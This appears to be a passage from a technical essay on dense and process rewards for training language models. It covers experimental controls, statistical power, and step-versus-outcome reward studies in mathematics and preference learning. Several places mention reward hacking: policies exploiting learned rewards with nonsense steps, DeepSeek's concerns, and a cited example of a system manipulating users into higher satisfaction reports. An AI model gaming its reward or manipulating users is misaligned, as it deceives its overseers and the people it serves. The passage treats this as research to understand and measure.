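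New human labels on the policy's latest answers address the cause more directly, because they cover the kind of text that the old reward model misjudged. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that spreading the same distance $d$ over $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold score. They assume that each new reward model is as hard to exploit as the last, and expect the estimate to fail when the rounds become too short. Each round also requires new annotations, which for segment rewards means marking errors in the new answers.

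## Testing whether finer rewards gave a better policy

A policy trained on finer rewards can avoid every exploit described above and still be no better than one trained on a single overall score, so a developer has to compare the two. But finer rewards usually come with extra labels, extra computation and another round of tuning, each of which can improve a policy by itself.

### Changing one thing at a time

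New information, division by aspect and earlier placement need separate tests. With error marks like those in QA-Feedback, a developer could run these three:

| Question | One policy gets | The other policy gets |
|---|---|---|
| Does new information help? | One score at the end, learned from overall preferences | One score at the end, learned from error marks that cost the same |
| Does division by aspect help? | One score at the end, learned from error marks | Separate aspect scores from the same marks, added together at the end |
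| Does earlier placement help? | The aspect scores, added together at the end | The same aspect scores, each at the end of its segment |

The right-hand policy in each row is the left-hand policy in the next, so the test needs four policies in total. Wu and colleagues compared only the two extremes in their question-answering experiment.

To test whether the placement of rewards matters, the developer must keep the total reward the same. In the running example, one policy would get 0.4 at token 80, and the other would get 0.3, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.3 at the ends of the four sentences. The result applies only to scores of similar quality, since early rewards may help when the false sentence gets a low score and do harm when it doesn't.

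Several other things have to match in any of these tests:

| Hold equal | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One policy begins with a lead |
| Cost of the labels | The better policy had more annotation behind it |
| Tuning effort | A carefully tuned new method beats a neglected baseline |
| Generated tokens and training time | Extra computation produces the gain |
| Distance from the reference model | One policy has had more optimisation than the other |
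| Test prompts and judge | A difference between the tests looks like a difference between the policies |

The judge should also be a model or person that supplied no rewards during training. If the policies being compared can't be matched exactly, the developer should report the difference. In Nikulkov's experiments, for example, the frozen version of TCRM scored about as well as ordinary PPO, but its KL divergence from the reference model was 26% lower.

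Tuning can raise accuracy as much as a new method does. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tests a method that trains on prompts of medium difficulty. On Qwen3-0.6B, the method raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and so did doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO. When training continued to twice the original budget, the method's lead shrank to 0.5 points, which could be chance. The method mostly made learning faster, but a developer who had tested only the original settings would have credited it with a lasting improvement.

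### How many comparisons are enough

If a judge picks a winner in n independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate p is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 decided comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A win rate of 52% is therefore less than one standard error above an even split, and its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 56%. Two equally good policies would produce a win rate at least 2 points from 50%, in either direction, about 40% of the time.

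A small advantage takes a lot of data to establish. If the true win rate is 52%, a test needs about 4,900 decided comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. If it is 55%, about 780 are enough. Ties and verdicts that change with the order of the answers don't count as decided, so the test needs more prompts than that. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,000 pairs for Nikulkov, 9.2% were ties and another 22.8% changed with the order. At that rate, 500 decided comparisons take about 735 prompts.

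This formula covers only the random variation from which prompts are in the test. Training with a different random seed would produce a different policy, so a developer also has to measure the variation between runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side. ALaRM's win rate against the weighted sum was 54.0% ± 5.9 over three seeds. If the 5.9 is a standard deviation, the interval runs from about 39% to 69%.

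Even six seeds can be too few to confirm a gain. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* found a gain on Qwen3-1.7B with six seeds but not with eighteen new ones. More seeds also can't make up for a small test set. The team found a gain of 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B in three separate studies, but all three used the same 200 test problems, and the interval included zero once the analysis accounted for the choice of problems. When the team scored the policies on 1,543 other problems, the gain was the same and the interval was above zero.

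Trying more reward variants makes it more likely that one will look better by luck. If a developer runs independent tests of five useless rewards at the 5% level, the probability that at least one looks significant is about 23%. The simplest protection is to retrain the winner and the baseline with new seeds and compare them on new prompts.

### Rewarding steps or final answers in mathematics

Mathematics offers better tests than open-ended writing, because a program can check the final answer and people can usually agree on whether a step is right. Researchers call a reward for the final answer an *outcome reward* and a reward for the steps a *process reward*.

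*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often people found a wrong step. One solution, for instance, correctly multiplied six face masks by two but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

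| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 samples | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation only | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then an outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
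| Imitation, then a process reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone got nearly as many answers right as imitating full human solutions, but with many more faulty steps. With a reward model, it made almost no difference whether the labels were for steps or final answers. Uesato and colleagues explain this by noting that their outcome-trained reward model, which learned to predict at every step whether the final answer would be right, matched people's step labels more often (85%) than it matched the outcomes (77%). Recognising a sound step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer.

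The table mostly measures the benefit of choosing among 96 samples. When each policy gave a single greedy answer, the error rate was 31.2% after training with the outcome-trained reward model and 34.4% with the process reward model, compared with 41.1% after imitation only. The comparison wasn't equal, because the process reward model learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome model's parameters. The step-error rates are also uncertain, because they come from 200 problems per policy and the 3.4% could be anything from 0.0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to object to a step.

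The team sampled 96 candidates and fine-tuned the policy on the one with the highest score, rather than using a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO. The process reward model therefore chose steps for the policy to imitate but never supplied a reward for each step.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a much clearer advantage for step labels. The study didn't train a policy with either reward, although people often cite the result as evidence for dense rewards in training. A fixed model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The process reward model's choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, more often than the outcome-trained model's choice or a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each,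 its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model.

The large process and outcome reward models had different training sets. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions for the process model, and the team chose many of those solutions because they were convincing but wrong. The outcome model learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled without that selection, so differences between the models could have come from the sampling rather than the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels were still clearly better at every amount of data. In the same experiments, the team estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

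This is good evidence that step labels make a better selector, but it doesn't establish that they make a better training reward. A selector scores solutions from a model that isn't learning from those scores, whereas a policy in training can learn to exploit the scores, as it did by producing nonsense steps in Gao, Xu and colleagues' PPO runs.

### DeepSeek's objections and PRIME's answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made outcome rewards much more prominent. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, using rewards based only on rules that checked the final answer and the format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

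The paper gives three reasons for leaving out process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources. DeepSeek describes these as lessons from failed attempts and adds that such methods could still produce good reasoning models. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which would have given the policy plenty of time to learn to exploit errors in a learned reward.

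The objection applied to every learned reward for reasoning tasks, including one that scores only complete responses. DeepSeek used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety when it trained the later model, R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. According to the paper, more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, suggests that these rewards were workable at that point because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

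PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues proposed in the same year, avoids some of these difficulties. It trains a reward model on final outcomes and gets token rewards from probability ratios, as ImplicitPRM does, so steps don't have to be defined or labeled. The reward model is still trained on new solutions as the policy produces them. Cui and colleagues report better results than with outcome rewards alone.

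*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced ImplicitPRM, reports that adding step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no further improvement. Those labels came from sampled continuations, so the result doesn't show that human step labels would be useless.

PRIME's gains and DeepSeek's experience are compatible. A reward model that keeps learning from outcomes may be harder to exploit than a fixed one, and DeepSeek trained at a very large scale. A developer can't tell from either result whether step rewards are worth the extra computation, because that requires a comparison with equal computation.

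### Counting tokens and hours

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tests whether step rewards estimated by sampling give a better policy. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems with numeric answers. The dense reward method divides each solution into six segments and samples four continuations from each of the five cuts. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success at that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that estimate from its start to its end. If one continuation in four succeeds before a segment and three in four succeed after it, the segment gets a reward of +0.5. GRPO then adds the segment's reward to the usual advantage for the whole solution.

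After the same number of updates, the policy trained with the sampled reward scored 1.5 points higher than the one trained with plain GRPO. But the continuations used so many tokens that a budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO. With that budget, the policy trained with the sampled reward scored 14.3 points lower.

Comparing the methods at equal training time puts the sampled reward at less of a disadvantage than comparing them at equal token counts, because the software can generate continuations in large batches and doesn't train on them. One update with the sampled reward used about twelve times as many tokens as an update with plain GRPO but took only about four times as long. With equal training time, the sampled reward was 7.8 points behind plain GRPO.

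The team also tried fewer continuations. The table gives the difference from plain GRPO in percentage points, averaged over twelve new seeds.

| Continuations from each cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The equal-time comparisons in this table were exploratory, and they stop at the sampled reward's short training time, when the policy trained with it had received only a few dozen updates. A later study, planned in advance, allowed longer solutions and gave four dense rewards as much time as plain GRPO needed to use its full token budget. The reward with four continuations finished 3.3 points behind plain GRPO. The reward with one continuation finished 1.1 points behind, but the interval, −2.8 to +0.5, included zero. A version that made four updates on each batch also trailed by 1.1 points, and one that also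 trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2.

The 14.3-point deficit was partly due to a tight length limit. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the starting model's solutions, so the policies also had to learn to finish in time. With a 768-token limit, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points, still too large to be chance. Similar deficits appeared with three Qwen3 models and on GSM8K.

Updates that pointed in a promising direction weren't enough to predict success. The team separately estimated which direction would raise accuracy most, then compared it with the sampled reward's updates, using only the part of each update that plain GRPO couldn't produce by reweighting whole solutions. The two agreed closely, with an average cosine of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. Yet when the team gave the sampled reward a high weight, it finished 12.4 points behind plain GRPO after the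 same number of updates. The agreement stayed high while accuracy fell, so checking a reward on a few batches can't replace training with it.

### Beyond sampled rewards and small models

The study also tested a dense reward that needs no continuations, using a *critic*, a simple regression that predicted success from the policy's internal representations. With the same number of tokens, one version scored 0.4 points below plain GRPO, which could be chance, and another scored 0.7 points above it. Fitting the critic added nearly a quarter to the training time. With the same training time, the first version was 1.2 points behind plain GRPO and the second was 0.7 points behind.

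This critic explained only about a quarter of the variation. Its squared error was 0.057, compared with about 0.076 for always predicting the average. It also learned from the same final answers as plain GRPO. A process reward model trained on human step labels could be more accurate and would add new information, but the study tested neither such a model nor PRIME's separately trained reward model at equal cost.

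The equal-cost experiments used models with up to 4 billion parameters and short training runs. In 43 separate runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, no dense reward beat the average gain from outcome rewards, but those runs weren't matched for cost. Larger models, longer solutions or different hardware could change the balance between generating text and updating the policy. In its developers' tests, VinePPO, which samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, reached PPO's best accuracy in up to a third of the time and also beat GRPO. The equal-cost study used VinePPO's credit assignment method but not its full training recipe, so the two results don't directly conflict.

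The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that sampling continuations to score steps was a poor use of computation for small models on short maths problems. The theorem by Jia and colleagues doesn't account for computation, so it can't settle the wider question.

### What carries over to human preferences

A sampled reward for an essay would take at least as much compute as one for a maths solution, because a reward model would have to score every continuation. Methods that rescore edited text, such as S2T-RLHF, also need extra compute for scoring, but less of it.

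The preference for outcome rewards doesn't carry over as easily to RLHF, where the overall reward is also a learned estimate. A factuality model that reads one sentence alongside its source may make fewer mistakes than a model that predicts which of two long answers people prefer. DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking applies to both, so it isn't a reason to favour a single overall score.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so a reward for the answer discourages it indirectly. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as in their example of a system that manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction. Similarly, a confident false sentence may make an answer more persuasive and raise its overall reward. Labels for individual sentences could then correct the overall score as well as speed up learning,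 so the information they add may be more valuable in RLHF than in maths.

Step labels in mathematics, however, have a firmer basis than relevance labels in essays. An annotator can compare a solution with a reference answer, while two people may disagree for good reasons about whether a sentence is relevant. Success is also harder to measure for essays, because a preference test needs people or a model judge, whereas a program can grade thousands of maths answers at almost no cost.

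A developer can still measure the result and the steps separately. For long answers, that means asking people which answer they prefer overall and counting errors in individual sentences. Wu and colleagues did both, and either measure alone would have been misleading.

### The main preference studies

The studies below rarely change only one thing. The detoxification experiment, S2T-RLHF and *Grad2Reward* come closest to testing the effect of placing rewards earlier, because they keep the judgments behind the rewards the same. The rubric and checklist studies mainly test new information. None of the studies separates the effects of new information, division by aspect and earlier placement.

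| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, detoxification | Reward after each sentence instead of at the end | Starting model, classifier, and total reward apart from a constant | The classifier that supplied the reward |
| Wu and colleagues, question answering | Placement, information and aspects together | Starting policy and annotation time per question | Crowdworkers |
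| Lai and colleagues, ALaRM | Aspect rewards added above a threshold | Starting policy and overall reward model | gpt-3.5-turbo and the reward models |
| Yoon and colleagues, TLCR | Token rewards learned from GPT-4's edits | Policy model and PPO | GPT-4 and five people |
| Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics | Material given to the training judge | Policy model, GRPO and training judge | The training judge, plus questions with known answers |
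| Viswanathan and colleagues, checklists | A checklist for each instruction | Policy model, training judge and number of scores per item | Five benchmarks |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, highlights | Rewrites of disliked passages instead of ordinary choices | Policy model and, in one test, number of training pairs | People |
| Chen and colleagues, S2T-RLHF | Division of the overall reward among sentences and tokens | Reward model and number of updates, but not training time | GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model |
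| *Grad2Reward* | Division of rubric rewards among tokens | Rubrics and training judge | A different, stronger model |
| Chai and colleagues, MA-RLHF | Groups of tokens treated as one action | Reward model and reward at the end | People, on 50 examples per test, and GPT-4 |
| Nikulkov, TCRM | Reward model training and the value model | Policy model, PPO and reward at the end | Gemini 3 Pro |
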